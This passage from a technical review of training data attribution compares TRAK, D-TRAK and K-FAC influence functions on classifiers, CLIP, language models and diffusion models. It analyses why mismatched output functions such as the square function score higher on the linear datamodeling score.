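Even if the margin is much more linear in the training set than the loss, this matters less for the LDS than one might expect, because the LDS compares only ranks and switching from margin to loss just reverses them. Scores that predicted an additive margin perfectly would, with their signs flipped, also rank the retrained models perfectly by loss, despite the loss's curvature. Park and colleagues warn that no additive attribution method can predict an output function well if the function is not close to linear in the training examples. This is right for measures of error such as the mean squared difference, which depend on the predicted values, not just their ranks.

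Margin and loss rank subsets the same way for a test example when each subset has one trained model. Averaging over seeds can change this because loss is a nonlinear function of margin. For example, two seeds might give margins of 0 and 8 on one subset, and 3 and 3 on another. The first subset has the higher average margin (4 against 3), but it also has the higher average loss (0.35 against 0.05), nearly all of it from the run with margin 0. Such differences in ranking should be common only where the margin varies a lot between seeds.

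The choice of target therefore makes little difference for a classifier, but the feature function still affects the scores. For a score computed from a single model, only the kernel matrix can change the order of the training examples. The outer products in this matrix have a weight of 1 with TRAK's margin and (1 − p)² with the loss, whereas the exact Hessian of the linearised model weights them by p(1 − p).

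In this illustration, three training examples, A, B and C, have two-dimensional margin gradients, and a query example has margin gradient (1, 1). The scores below omit the leverage correction (the denominator in the one-step Newton formula) and, for the loss kernel, the common factor from the query gradient.

| Example | Gradient | p | Score, margin kernel | Score, exact weights | Score, loss kernel |
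|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1.74 | 1.98 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.97 | 9.90 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

With the margin, the kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Multiplying its inverse by the query gradient gives (1/3, 1/3). Taking the dot product with A's gradient gives 1/3, and multiplying by A's loss weight of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.167. With the loss, the diagonal entries are 0.2501 and 0.0101 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.0001, so the same multiplication by the inverse gives roughly (4, 99). A's score is about 4 × 0.5 = 2, and B's is about 99 × 0.1 = 9.9.

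The loss kernel ranks B far ahead of A, while the exact weights and the margin kernel both rank A first. Almost all the information about the second direction comes from B, which the model already fits well. The exact Hessian gives B a weight of 0.09, but the loss kernel gives it only 0.01. This makes the direction look nine times flatter than it is, and inverting the kernel inflates B's score accordingly. The loss kernel understates an example's curvature by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.99. The margin kernel exaggerates A's lead, making its score five times B's, compared with 1.8 times under the exact weights. Restoring the leverage correction would raise both exact scores a great deal but leave their order unchanged.

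The two sets of weights would agree on average if the labels were as uncertain as the model's predictions. Among examples where a binary classifier gives one label probability 0.9, one in ten would then have the other label. The average of (1 − p)² over the group would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, the same as p(1 − p). A network that has nearly memorised its training set gives a low probability to few of the training labels, so the loss kernel comes out too small.

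The margin kernel uses equal weights in place of the exact ones, but restoring the exact weights lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 in the TRAK paper's ablations, as the previous section noted. Adding the leverage correction as well raised the LDS only from 0.403 to 0.430, and the leverage correction alone made no difference. One possible reason is numerical. These experiments projected the gradients to 2,000 dimensions, and a matrix of that size needs well over 2,000 examples with appreciable weight to have a stable inverse. If the network fits most images with p above 0.999, their exact weights are below 0.001 and a minority of hard images determines the matrix. Equal weights avoid this problem, while the loss kernel would make it worse because its weights for the same images are below 0.000001.

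According to Zheng and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that TRAK does worse on classification with the gradient of the loss L than with the gradient of log(exp(L) − 1), even when the loss is the target. Since exp(L) is 1/p, the second function is log((1 − p)/p), the margin with its sign reversed. The finding fits the analysis above, in which mainly the kernel matrix changes. But Zheng and colleagues give no figures for it, and the ablation appendix of the TRAK paper has no run that swaps one gradient for the other. The closest run omits the loss weight, a factor that loss gradients would contain, and still uses margin gradients.

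Another ablation suggests that the kernel matrix may not account for the whole gap. TRAK averages over several models, and Park and colleagues average the loss weights separately from the rest of the score before multiplying the two. When they multiplied within each model and averaged afterwards, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.416. Loss gradients have the weight 1 − p built in, so the weights can't be averaged separately. Loss gradients also multiply each model's contribution by its 1 − p on the query example. This is harmless with one model, but in an average over a hundred it gives the most weight to the models that fit that example worst.

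It is therefore hard to tell from the published numbers how much the choice between margin and loss matters in practice. One comparison suggests that its effect can be small compared with that of other decisions, such as which layers to use. On QNLI, restricting TRAK to last-layer gradients cut its LDS by about two thirds, from 0.589 to 0.195. Classical influence functions, which use last-layer loss gradients and an estimate of the true Hessian, scored almost the same, at 0.19, even though the two methods differ in more than their output functions.

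### Image-text models

The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so the language model BERT acts as a two-class classifier and the margin can be used as the output function without changes. A tanh just before BERT's classification layer made the outputs saturate, and Park and colleagues raised the LDS by removing it.

CLIP is further from an ordinary classifier. It learns from pairs of images and captions by mapping each image and caption to a vector, and training makes the vectors similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. Within a batch of n pairs, let S_ij be the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss for pair i combines two n-way classification problems, picking the right caption for the image and picking the right image for the caption. If p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the correct choices, the loss is −log p_1 − log p_2.

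Park and colleagues take the sum of the two margins,

f = log(p_1/(1 − p_1)) + log(p_2/(1 − p_2)).

In terms of similarities, the first of these margins is −log Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij − S_ii). The second line of the formula printed in the TRAK paper mistakenly sums over all n captions, including the correct one. The extra term turns the margin into log p_1 and the whole expression into minus the loss, so implementing the formula as printed gives the output function that Park and colleagues advise against.

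The reduction to logistic regression is also less exact here than for a classifier. The sum of the two margins determines the sum of the two losses only if we know how the total margin is split between the two directions. The error is small if matching the image to the caption is about as hard as matching the caption to the image for a given pair. A harder problem is that p_1 and p_2 depend on the other pairs in the batch, of which there were 600 in these experiments. The influence formula assumes that the training loss is a sum of separate terms, one per example, and a contrastive loss doesn't have that form.

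The method still found influential data. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, Park and colleagues removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained ten times. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on a normalised scale. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own vector space lowered it by 0.11. There was no significant effect from removing the 400 examples picked by TracIn, which takes inner products of loss gradients without a kernel matrix. Cosine similarity is neither the margin nor the loss, so the scores carried over to a related quantity. Because TracIn uses the loss and also lacks a kernel matrix, the comparison with it cannot separate the effect of the margin from that of the kernel matrix.

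### Language models

A language model makes one prediction per token, and each prediction is a classification over the whole vocabulary. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, take the sum of token margins that Park and colleagues used for mT5, their masked-word model, and apply it to GPT-2-style models, which predict each token from the ones before it:

f = Σ_t log(p_t/(1 − p_t)),

where p_t is the probability of the actual token at position t. They call this a mean margin although the formula is a sum, which makes no difference when every text has the same length. For the loss weight they use 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average of the p_t.

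This weight cannot be exact, because a sum of margins does not determine the loss. The true gradient of the summed loss, −Σ_t (1 − p_t)∇f_t, gives each token its own weight, while TRAK's approximation gives every token in the text the same weight. In a text of two tokens, one hard to predict (p = 0.5) and one easy (p = 0.99), the true gradient weights them 0.5 and 0.01. The approximation gives both 0.255, so the easy token counts as much as the hard one, even though the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Ordinary text is full of predictable tokens, such as the second half of a long name, so the error could be large.

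Engstrom and colleagues used these scores to choose the training data that would most improve a model on a given task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They chose from a web crawl split into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They computed scores from four models with 125 million parameters each, averaged the scores over sample questions from the task, and trained new models on the highest-ranked data. On four tasks, the new 125-million-parameter models matched or beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two methods that select text resembling the task often did no better than random selection.

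Engstrom and colleagues scored data with the margin but judged the models by the log-probability of the correct answer. This mismatch would hardly matter for a classifier and a single test example, but it matters here because they average over many questions. The margin counts every question equally, while loss gradients would weight each one by one minus the probability of its correct answer. A question answered correctly with probability 0.99 would get a weight of 0.01, and one answered correctly with probability 0.1 would get a weight of 0.9. If the goal is to lower the average loss, the second question should count more. The margin still worked well, but the loss might have worked better as the query function.

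The ranking argument also no longer holds when there are several tokens, even without averaging over seeds, because the sum of margins does not determine the loss. The margin and the loss are therefore different targets for text, and an LDS computed for one need not resemble the LDS for the other.

Text generated by the model has no correct label. One can treat the generated tokens as the labels and use the loss on the whole sequence, but the gradient of this loss comes mostly from the few tokens the model was unsure about. Those tokens may reflect interesting decisions, or they may just be places where several synonyms would have worked. The sum of token margins has the opposite bias, since it gives full weight to filler.

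Taking the margin of the whole sequence does not help, because for a long text it nearly equals minus the loss. The margin, log(P/(1 − P)), compares the probability P of the text with the total probability of every other text the model could have produced, which is almost 1. For example, if a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at each step, P is about 0.00001, and the margin is almost exactly log P, which is minus the loss.

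A more informative comparison is with one chosen alternative:

log P(answer A | question) − log P(answer B | question).

This is the log-odds of A if the model had to give one of the two answers, so it restores the two-class problem that the margin came from. If each answer is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and the function is o_A − o_B. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Many training documents about Australian cities will raise the probability of both "Sydney" and "Canberra". Taking the difference cancels much of their influence, leaving the documents that raise the probability of one answer more than the other. Only the query gradient needs to change, since the model was still trained on its ordinary loss. The scores depend on the alternative, so comparing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" should turn up different documents.

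## The finding that mismatched functions score better on diffusion models

When a diffusion model's training loss and the target are both the simple loss, the matched choice is to use the simple loss throughout. Zheng and colleagues "fortuitously" found that several other functions gave a much higher LDS.

D-TRAK, short for diffusion-TRAK, is their name for TRAK with any such function in all three places and no loss weight.

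### The functions they tried

Most of the exploratory work used CIFAR-2, here 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, and a diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters. For the LDS, Zheng and colleagues trained 192 networks, three on each of 64 random halves of the training set. They measured the target on 1,000 held-out photographs and 1,000 images generated by the original model, using all 1,000 timesteps and three draws of noise at each. They computed the attribution scores from the original model alone. They averaged its gradients over 10, 100 or 1,000 evenly spaced timesteps, with one draw of noise at each, and used a random projection to reduce the result to 4,096 numbers.

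Each function's gradient at a noisy image is Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of the predicted noise and the vector v weights the prediction's 3,072 entries. The functions differ only in v.

| Function | Definition, before averaging over noise and timesteps | Weights v |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | ‖ε − ε_θ‖² | 2(ε_θ − ε) |
| Negative ELBO | w_t ‖ε − ε_θ‖², where w_t is the ELBO's weight for timestep t | 2w_t(ε_θ − ε) |
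| Square function | ‖ε_θ‖² | 2ε_θ |
| Average | Mean of the entries of ε_θ | 1/3,072 for every entry |
| 1-norm | Sum of the absolute values of the entries | The sign of each entry |
| 2-norm | ‖ε_θ‖, the length of the predicted noise | ε_θ/‖ε_θ‖ |
| Maximum norm | Largest absolute value among the entries | 1 or −1 for one entry, 0 for the rest |

The last five functions ignore the true noise ε, so they can't measure how far a prediction is from it. For example, if the true noise were (1, −1), the square function would equal 2 both for a perfect prediction and for a prediction of (−1, 1), which has a squared error of 8. A network trained to minimise the square function would learn to predict zero noise for every input.

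The square function also looks wrong as a replacement for the training loss. If the network predicts the noise on a training example perfectly, the loss gradient there is zero, so according to the influence formula, removing the example would not change the parameters. But the gradient of the square function on the same example can still be large, so D-TRAK can give the example a high score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call these substitutions "theoretically incorrect".

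### The results on CIFAR-2

Zheng and colleagues report the LDS as a percentage, so 24.78 in the table means a rank correlation of about 0.25. The column headings give the number of timesteps.

| Feature function | Held-out, 10 | Held-out, 100 | Held-out, 1,000 | Generated, 10 | Generated, 100 | Generated, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss (TRAK) | 10.66 | 19.50 | 22.42 | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
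| Negative ELBO | 8.46 | 9.07 | 13.19 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 5.80 |
| Square function | 24.78 | 30.81 | 32.37 | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
| Average | 24.91 | 29.15 | 30.39 | 16.76 | 20.82 | 21.48 |
| 1-norm | 23.44 | 30.36 | 32.29 | 15.10 | 21.99 | 23.78 |
| 2-norm | 24.72 | 30.91 | 32.35 | 15.75 | 22.44 | 23.82 |
| Maximum norm | 5.22 | 11.54 | 22.25 | 3.99 | 8.11 | 15.94 |

The square function with ten timesteps scores higher than the simple loss with a thousand on both kinds of image, using a hundredth of the gradient computations. Adding timesteps helps the simple loss more, but the square function still leads by about ten points on held-out photographs when both use all the timesteps.

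Four of the six alternatives beat the simple loss, but these results are not all independent. The gradients of the square function and the 2-norm point in the same direction for any one noisy image. The two functions differ only in how much weight each noisy image gets when the gradients are averaged, so it is not surprising that their scores agree to within half a point. The result for the average function is more informative. Its weights are the same for every entry and every image, so they contain no information about the true noise or the prediction. Its gradient reflects only how the network's output as a whole changes with the parameters, and this was enough to beat the simple loss by eight points with 1,000 timesteps.

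The maximum norm also leaves out the true noise, but it scores well below the simple loss with 10 or 100 timesteps and roughly matches it with 1,000. Leaving out the true noise is therefore not enough to make a good feature function. The maximum norm uses the gradient of only one output entry out of 3,072 for each noisy image, which may be why its score depends so heavily on the number of timesteps.

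The ELBO result shows that a mismatch alone doesn't help either. With ten timesteps (1, 101, and so on up to 901) and σ_t² equal to β_t, about nine tenths of the ELBO's weight falls on timestep 1, so the feature is close to the gradient at a single, almost noiseless timestep. That gradient carries little information, so the low LDS is expected.

### Interpolating between the two functions

To see how the LDS changes between the simple loss and the square function, Zheng and colleagues mixed the two. For a number η between 0 and 1, they took the gradient of

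η · L_square + (1 − η)(L_simple − L_square),

for which the weights are

v = 2(ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε).

At η = 1 this is the square function. At η = 0.5 it is the simple loss, up to a constant factor. At η = 0 the weights are −2ε, so they depend on the true noise but not on the prediction.

The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, the one value to use according to the theory, and rose as η moved away from it in either direction. This held for 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps.

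To see what happens to the weights, suppose the true noise is (1, −1) and the network predicts (0.9, −1.1), which is fairly accurate.

| η | v/2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −1.1) |
| 0.75 | (0.425, −0.575) |
| 0.5 | (−0.05, −0.05) |
| 0.25 | (−0.525, 0.475) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) |

The functions at the two ends, η = 0 and η = 1, are nearly the same apart from their sign. The sign has no effect on D-TRAK because the same function is used for the query and the training examples, and the two minus signs cancel. When the network predicts well, the two ends should therefore give similar features, and the rise towards both looks like a single effect. The prediction and the true noise cancel only near the middle, leaving a small residual that points in a different direction.

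Results are good near η = 0, the point at which the true noise supplies all the weights, so the first table does not show that a function should leave out the true noise. Scores are poor when the weights come from the difference between the true noise and the prediction. Zheng and colleagues infer that functions like the square function retain more of the information in the Jacobian, but they do not test this directly.

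### Changing the target

In the main experiments, Zheng and colleagues always measured the simple loss on the retrained models. In an appendix, they also measured other functions, which tests whether the result depends on the target. The scores below are for held-out photographs, with 100 timesteps.

| Feature function | Target: simple loss | Target: negative ELBO | Target: square function |
|---|---|---|---|
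| Simple loss | 19.50 | 20.54 | 0.16 |
| Negative ELBO | 9.07 | 15.65 | 0.13 |
| Square function | 30.81 | 27.06 | 0.57 |
| 1-norm | 30.36 | 27.40 | 0.55 |
| Maximum norm | 11.54 | 13.53 | −0.23 |

With the ELBO as the target, the square function still beats the simple loss, but its lead falls from 11.3 points to 6.5. On generated images, the lead falls from 10.6 points to 6.4.

The last column is odder, because D-TRAK with the square function predicts the simple loss fairly well but doesn't predict the square function itself at all. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the square function may be far from linear in the training examples, in which case no additive score could predict it. This is possible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every row uses one function in all three places. For a model trained on the simple loss, the matched way to predict the square function would combine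 a square-function gradient for the query with simple-loss gradients for the training examples, and nobody ran that combination. Alternatively, the size of the predicted noise may vary mostly with the random seed, and no attribution method could predict that variation.

### Larger datasets and a fine-tuned model

Zheng and colleagues settled on the square function and repeated the comparison on the full CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. They trained a network of 118.8 million parameters on 5,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, at twice the resolution of CIFAR-10. The other two datasets came from ArtBench, a collection of paintings and prints. They used 5,000 works in two styles (ArtBench-2) and 12,500 in five (ArtBench-5). For these, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, by adding 25.5 million parameters and training only those. They raised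 the projection dimension to 32,768 for all of these runs.

| Dataset | Images | TRAK, 10 timesteps | D-TRAK, 10 | TRAK, 100 | D-TRAK, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | Held-out | 11.42 | 26.79 | 23.59 | 33.74 |
| | Generated | 5.78 | 18.82 | 15.87 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Held-out | 2.93 | 14.69 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| | Generated | 2.20 | 11.05 | 10.33 | 16.11 |
| CelebA | Held-out | 11.28 | 22.83 | 20.02 | 28.69 |
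| | Generated | 7.02 | 16.84 | 14.71 | 21.47 |
| ArtBench-2 | Held-out | 12.26 | 27.61 | 27.28 | 32.38 |
| | Generated | 7.78 | 24.16 | 20.02 | 26.53 |
| ArtBench-5 | Held-out | 9.79 | 22.84 | 21.03 | 27.46 |
| | Generated | 8.79 | 21.56 | 19.54 | 23.85 |

D-TRAK has a higher LDS than TRAK in every comparison, by a factor of between two and five with ten timesteps and between 1.2 and 1.6 with a hundred. D-TRAK with ten timesteps also scores higher than TRAK with a hundred in every row, although the margin on held-out ArtBench-2 images is only 0.33 points, which is within the sampling error. Most of the other differences are many times larger than the standard errors, which are roughly half a point.

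Among the other baselines, inner products of loss gradients without a kernel matrix scored about 5 on held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, and similarity in CLIP's vector space scored 8.54. Datamodels fitted to 512 retrained networks scored 16.94 and were still improving as the number of networks grew. So the kernel matrix matters a great deal for both TRAK and D-TRAK, and the choice of function adds another large gain.

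### Deleting the highest-scoring examples

An LDS depends on the chosen target, so Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that does not involve the simple loss. For each of 60 generated images, they deleted the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. If the deleted examples mattered, the new image should differ from the old one. They compared the two images using CLIP similarity and pixel distance. A bigger change means a lower CLIP similarity and a higher pixel distance.

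On CIFAR-2, the median CLIP similarity was 0.881 after deleting the training images D-TRAK selected and 0.943 after deleting those TRAK selected. The medians were 0.896 and 0.942 on CelebA, and 0.769 and 0.840 on ArtBench-2. Pixel distances also showed a larger change for D-TRAK, with a median of 8.97 on CIFAR-2 compared with 5.90 for TRAK. In one example, an image of a car still showed a car after deleting random training images or those TRAK selected, but showed something between a car and a horse after deleting those D-TRAK selected.

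This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the LDS, but the test is coarse. It removes 1,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-2 training set. A method could do well just by recognising cars, since deleting 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 cars would probably affect any picture of a car.

A later rerun strengthens this worry. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, which shares several authors with the D-TRAK paper, repeated the test and found weaker effects for D-TRAK, with CLIP similarities of 0.91 on CIFAR-2 and 0.93 on CelebA. The paper's own method compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images and doesn't use the model. It reached 0.92 and 0.94, and it changed the pixels more than D-TRAK did (a median distance of 8.43 against 7.68 on CIFAR-2). If a method that doesn't use the trained network does about as well, passing the removal test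 is weak evidence that D-TRAK has captured how this network learned. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that the training images D-TRAK selects matter more than those TRAK selects.

There is also evidence from a separate group, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026). In *GUDA*, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each without one of the ten classes, and identified the class whose removal most reduced the ELBO of a generated image. They then added up each method's attribution scores by class and checked how often the highest-scoring class matched the one found by retraining. Over 2,048 images, D-TRAK matched 60.9% of the time and TRAK only 11.8%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Similarity in CLIP's vector space did better than both, at 66.2%.

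Murata and colleagues attribute TRAK's failure to the difficulty of adapting influence functions to generative models that take no prompt. This can't fully explain the failure, because D-TRAK applies the same formula to the same model and differs only in the output function. Their experiment confirms that D-TRAK outperforms TRAK with another implementation, another target and the removal of whole classes. However, D-TRAK did worse than a comparison of image embeddings, which is a reason for caution about its merits.

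### Where the gap narrows

The main comparison uses the final trained model, which favours D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues computed scores from checkpoints saved during training and found that D-TRAK does best with the last one, while TRAK does best with an earlier one. On ArtBench-2, with 1,000 timesteps and the best checkpoint for each method, TRAK roughly matches D-TRAK. They discount this result because finding the best checkpoint means computing the attributions many times, and they consider a thousand gradients per example unrealistic. These are good reasons to prefer D-TRAK as a tool, but they matter less for judging whether the theory is wrong, since the matched function did about as well as the mismatched one given enough timesteps and a suitable checkpoint.

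Averaging over several models also closes the gap on ArtBench-2. Here each model trains on a random half of the data, and the scores use 100 timesteps and held-out images.

| Models averaged | TRAK | D-TRAK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.20 | 31.99 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 31.24 | 33.08 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 32.89 | 33.84 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 33.91 | 34.24 | 0.33 |

With eight models, the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. With only ten timesteps, however, D-TRAK still leads by more than 13 points after averaging eight models. The difference also persists on the other datasets. On CelebA, the difference at 100 timesteps falls only from 5.8 points to 4.7, and on CIFAR-2 it stays at about 6.8.

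In these runs, TRAK gets a higher LDS from a single model trained on half the data than from the model trained on all of it (25.52 against 23.59 on CIFAR-2), while D-TRAK gets a slightly lower one (32.26 against 33.74). The same pattern holds on CelebA and ArtBench-2, though Zheng and colleagues don't discuss it. Training on half the data for the same number of epochs means half as many updates, so the pattern may be related to TRAK's higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

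Mismatched functions score much better than TRAK when the number of timesteps is small. With more computation, their advantage ranges from large on CIFAR-2 to negligible on ArtBench-2. It is hard to tell why TRAK catches up on ArtBench-2, because that dataset differs from the other two in several ways at once, including the resolution, the prompts and the use of fine-tuning.

Other settings in the appendix matter less. Raising the projection dimension improves both methods until they level off. With a fixed budget of 100 gradients, using more noise draws and fewer timesteps hurts both methods, but it hurts TRAK more. Which timesteps are sampled also affects TRAK much more than D-TRAK. None of these changes removes D-TRAK's lead on CIFAR-2.

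### Selection, tuning and the missing theory

Zheng and colleagues found the square function by trying candidates and keeping those with a high LDS. Its success is unlikely to be luck, because they tried only six alternatives, the gaps in LDS are large, and the function they chose on CIFAR-2 also scored best on four other datasets. The more serious problem is that the search gives no rule for choosing a function when the model changes. Someone with a differently trained generative model would have to retrain dozens of networks to find out whether the square function, the average or something else works best.

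The damping raises a similar difficulty. Zheng and colleagues tried 27 damping values between 0.01 and 5 million and reported the highest LDS for each method. Both methods get the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores are higher than a user could count on, because without retrained networks a user has no LDS to tune against. For that case, Zheng and colleagues suggest inspecting the top-ranked training images by eye, which would favour visual similarity, or building a smaller benchmark.

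D-TRAK is nonetheless still used as a baseline. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) lists it and the method of Lin and colleagues among the most competitive methods based on influence functions.

Zheng and colleagues offer no theory of why mismatched functions score better. They say that it is "challenging to provide a satisfactory theoretical explanation" and conclude that, at least for non-convex losses, theory is not a reliable guide to good attribution. They do mention two possibly related results. The first is that loss gradients perform worse on classifiers, as discussed in the previous section. The second is that adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a classifier, often work better when the attacker follows the gradient of something other than the training loss. On their conference slides,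 they also ask whether the residual ε_θ − ε could lead to "gradient saturation", but they leave the question open.

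## Explanations for the success of mismatched functions

The gradients of the simple loss and the square function are

∇L_simple = E[2Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε)] and ∇L_square = E[2Jᵀε_θ],

where J is the Jacobian of the predicted noise and E averages over timesteps and noise. They differ only in the vector that multiplies J, which is the residual ε_θ − ε for the simple loss and the prediction ε_θ for the square function. Any explanation of D-TRAK's success has to say what is wrong with the residual. Published work suggests that it is too small, that it is too random, or that it spoils the kernel matrix.

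### A small residual

Zheng and colleagues deduce that the information in the Jacobian is "better retained" by functions like the square function. A trained network predicts the noise well, so the residual is small, and multiplying the Jacobian by a small vector seems to preserve little of its information.

Small residuals alone can't be the problem, because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients. If every residual shrank by a factor of 10, the gradients would shrink by 10 and the kernel matrix by 100, and these factors would cancel in φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z_i). To cause the problem, the residuals would have to shrink unevenly or point in an uninformative direction.

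Zheng and colleagues tested two variants of influence functions, relative influence and renormalised influence, which correct each training example's score for the size of its gradient. With 100 timesteps on held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, the variants had an LDS of 23.43 and 21.46, against 23.59 for TRAK. Uneven gradient sizes between training images are therefore probably not what holds TRAK back, though Zheng and colleagues don't present their results that way. The sizes could still be uneven between timesteps, because these corrections come after the averaging over timesteps.

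The direction of the residual is a more promising explanation. The best possible network predicts the average of all the noise vectors that could have produced x_t, so its residual is the part of the noise that no network could predict from x_t. The closer a network is to this optimum, the less its residual reflects errors that more training could fix.

This version fits the finding that TRAK does best with a checkpoint from before the end of training, while D-TRAK does best with the last one. A comparison across papers also fits it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained their CIFAR-2 model for about 800 epochs because they found that the 200-epoch procedure of Zheng and colleagues left models "noticeably undertrained". On generated images, TRAK's LDS was about a third lower with the longer training (10.3, compared with 15.87), and D-TRAK's was about a fifth lower (20.9, compared with 25.67).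 I would not put much weight on this comparison, since the two benchmarks also differ in their subsets, seeds and gradient samples.

### A noisy gradient

In the *Concept-TRAK* paper, Park and colleagues point to randomness in the simple loss. The loss depends on a random draw of noise through both the target ε and the noisy input x_t, so its gradient needs a lot of averaging to become reliable. They present the square function as a more stable alternative.

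Their own ablation gives this some support. In 48 test cases, the task was to find the images behind a learned concept among 100,000 others. Replacing random noise with a deterministic path from image to noise raised recall from 0.335 to 0.564, and then rescaling the gradient at every timestep to length 1 raised it to 0.955. The second gain is larger, which suggests that uneven gradient sizes between timesteps matter at least as much as randomness. But they added the changes in a fixed order, and retrieving a concept is a different task from predicting a loss.

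The LDS at different numbers of timesteps allows a more direct check. Suppose that noise in the gradients lowers the correlation in the same way as noise from training seeds. With m timesteps, the LDS should then be roughly

c / √(1 + a/m),

where c is the score with unlimited averaging and a measures the noise. Fitting this to the simple loss on held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, which scored 10.66 with 10 timesteps and 19.50 with 100, gives a of about 35 and c of about 22.7. The formula then predicts 22.3 for 1,000 timesteps, and the observed score was 22.42.

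Noise can therefore account for TRAK's poor score with ten timesteps, but according to this fit, even unlimited averaging would raise the score only to about 22.7. The square function reaches 32.37, so something else must explain the remaining gap of about ten points. The fit is rough because extra timesteps also cover more noise levels, which itself helps TRAK.

If the residual were uninformative, a gap would remain however many timesteps one used, as it does on CIFAR-2. On ArtBench-2, TRAK roughly closes the gap when it uses 1,000 timesteps and a well-chosen checkpoint, so noise and overtraining may explain the entire gap there.

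The square function is probably no less random, either. When the network predicts well, ε_θ is close to ε, so the vector multiplying J is nearly a copy of the random draw. If the square function has a steadier gradient, the part that survives averaging must be larger.

### A poor estimate of curvature

A third explanation concerns the kernel matrix, which approximates the curvature of the training loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive two candidates for this matrix.

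The first is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second derivative of the squared error in the network's output is twice the identity, so this matrix is

G = Σ_n E[2JᵀJ],

where the sum runs over training images. The true noise has dropped out, except that it still helps to determine the noisy input at which one evaluates J.

The second candidate is the empirical Fisher,

F = Σ_n ∇L_n ∇L_nᵀ, with ∇L_n = E[2Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε)].

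This is the matrix that TRAK uses when its output function is the simple loss. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) describes single-model TRAK in general as an influence function with an empirical Fisher. For a classifier, this description leaves out the factors of (1 − p)² between margin and loss gradients, but for the diffusion loss it is literally true.

For a single noisy image with residual r, the outer product in F is 4JᵀrrᵀJ, so rrᵀ appears where G has the identity. The squared error curves equally in every direction of the output, but F makes it look flat in directions where the network predicts well. Inverting F then exaggerates influence along those directions.

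An invented example shows how the square function could help. The output has two entries, each controlled by its own parameter, so J is the identity. The true noise has variance 1 in both entries, and the residuals have variance 0.01 in the first and 0.25 in the second. For the best possible predictor, the variance of the prediction is 1 minus the residual variance, or 0.99 and 0.75. The table gives the diagonal of each matrix, averaged over the noise.

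| Matrix built from | First parameter | Second parameter | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-loss gradients | 0.04 | 1.00 | 25 |
| Square-function gradients | 3.96 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| Gauss–Newton | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The simple loss makes one direction look 25 times as sharply curved as the other, when both are equally curved. The square function is off by only a third.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues observe that replacing the true noise with zero, as D-TRAK in effect does, changes the curvature estimate only because that estimate is an empirical Fisher. It would not change the Gauss–Newton matrix. They don't offer this as the reason for D-TRAK's success, and they call its insights "orthogonal" to their own work. But their observation suggests that the square function is the wrong loss and works by partly correcting a bad curvature estimate. If so, a method with the right curvature and the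 right loss should do even better.

### K-FAC influence against D-TRAK

K-FAC influence, which uses a layer-by-layer Gauss–Newton matrix, is such a method when the query function is the simple loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared it with TRAK and D-TRAK on 200 generated images per dataset, with the simple loss as the target. They retrained 500 networks for each of CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, five on each of 100 random halves of the data, and 250 for the full ArtBench training set. The table gives the LDS in per cent with the best damping value and, in brackets, with a default value.

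| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC influence | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10.3 (1.3) | 20.9 (0.1) | 26.7 (26.2) | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 (5.2) | 15.4 (0.9) | 22.6 (20.4) | 41.2 |
| ArtBench | 9.8 (7.5) | 13.8 (1.0) | 16.9 (16.0) | 21.3 |

"Exact retraining" means training one more network on each subset and using its loss as the prediction. K-FAC influence beats D-TRAK on all three datasets by three to seven points, with standard errors of about one point or less. Matched functions can therefore outperform mismatched ones, so D-TRAK's success does not justify abandoning the influence formula.

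A removal test supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. Deleting the 10% of CIFAR-2 that each method ranked highest for a generated image and then retraining raised the loss on that image by 0.0044 for K-FAC influence, 0.0037 for D-TRAK and 0.0031 for TRAK, compared with 0.0022 for deleting a random 10%. These are averages over only five images, with standard errors of about 0.0005.

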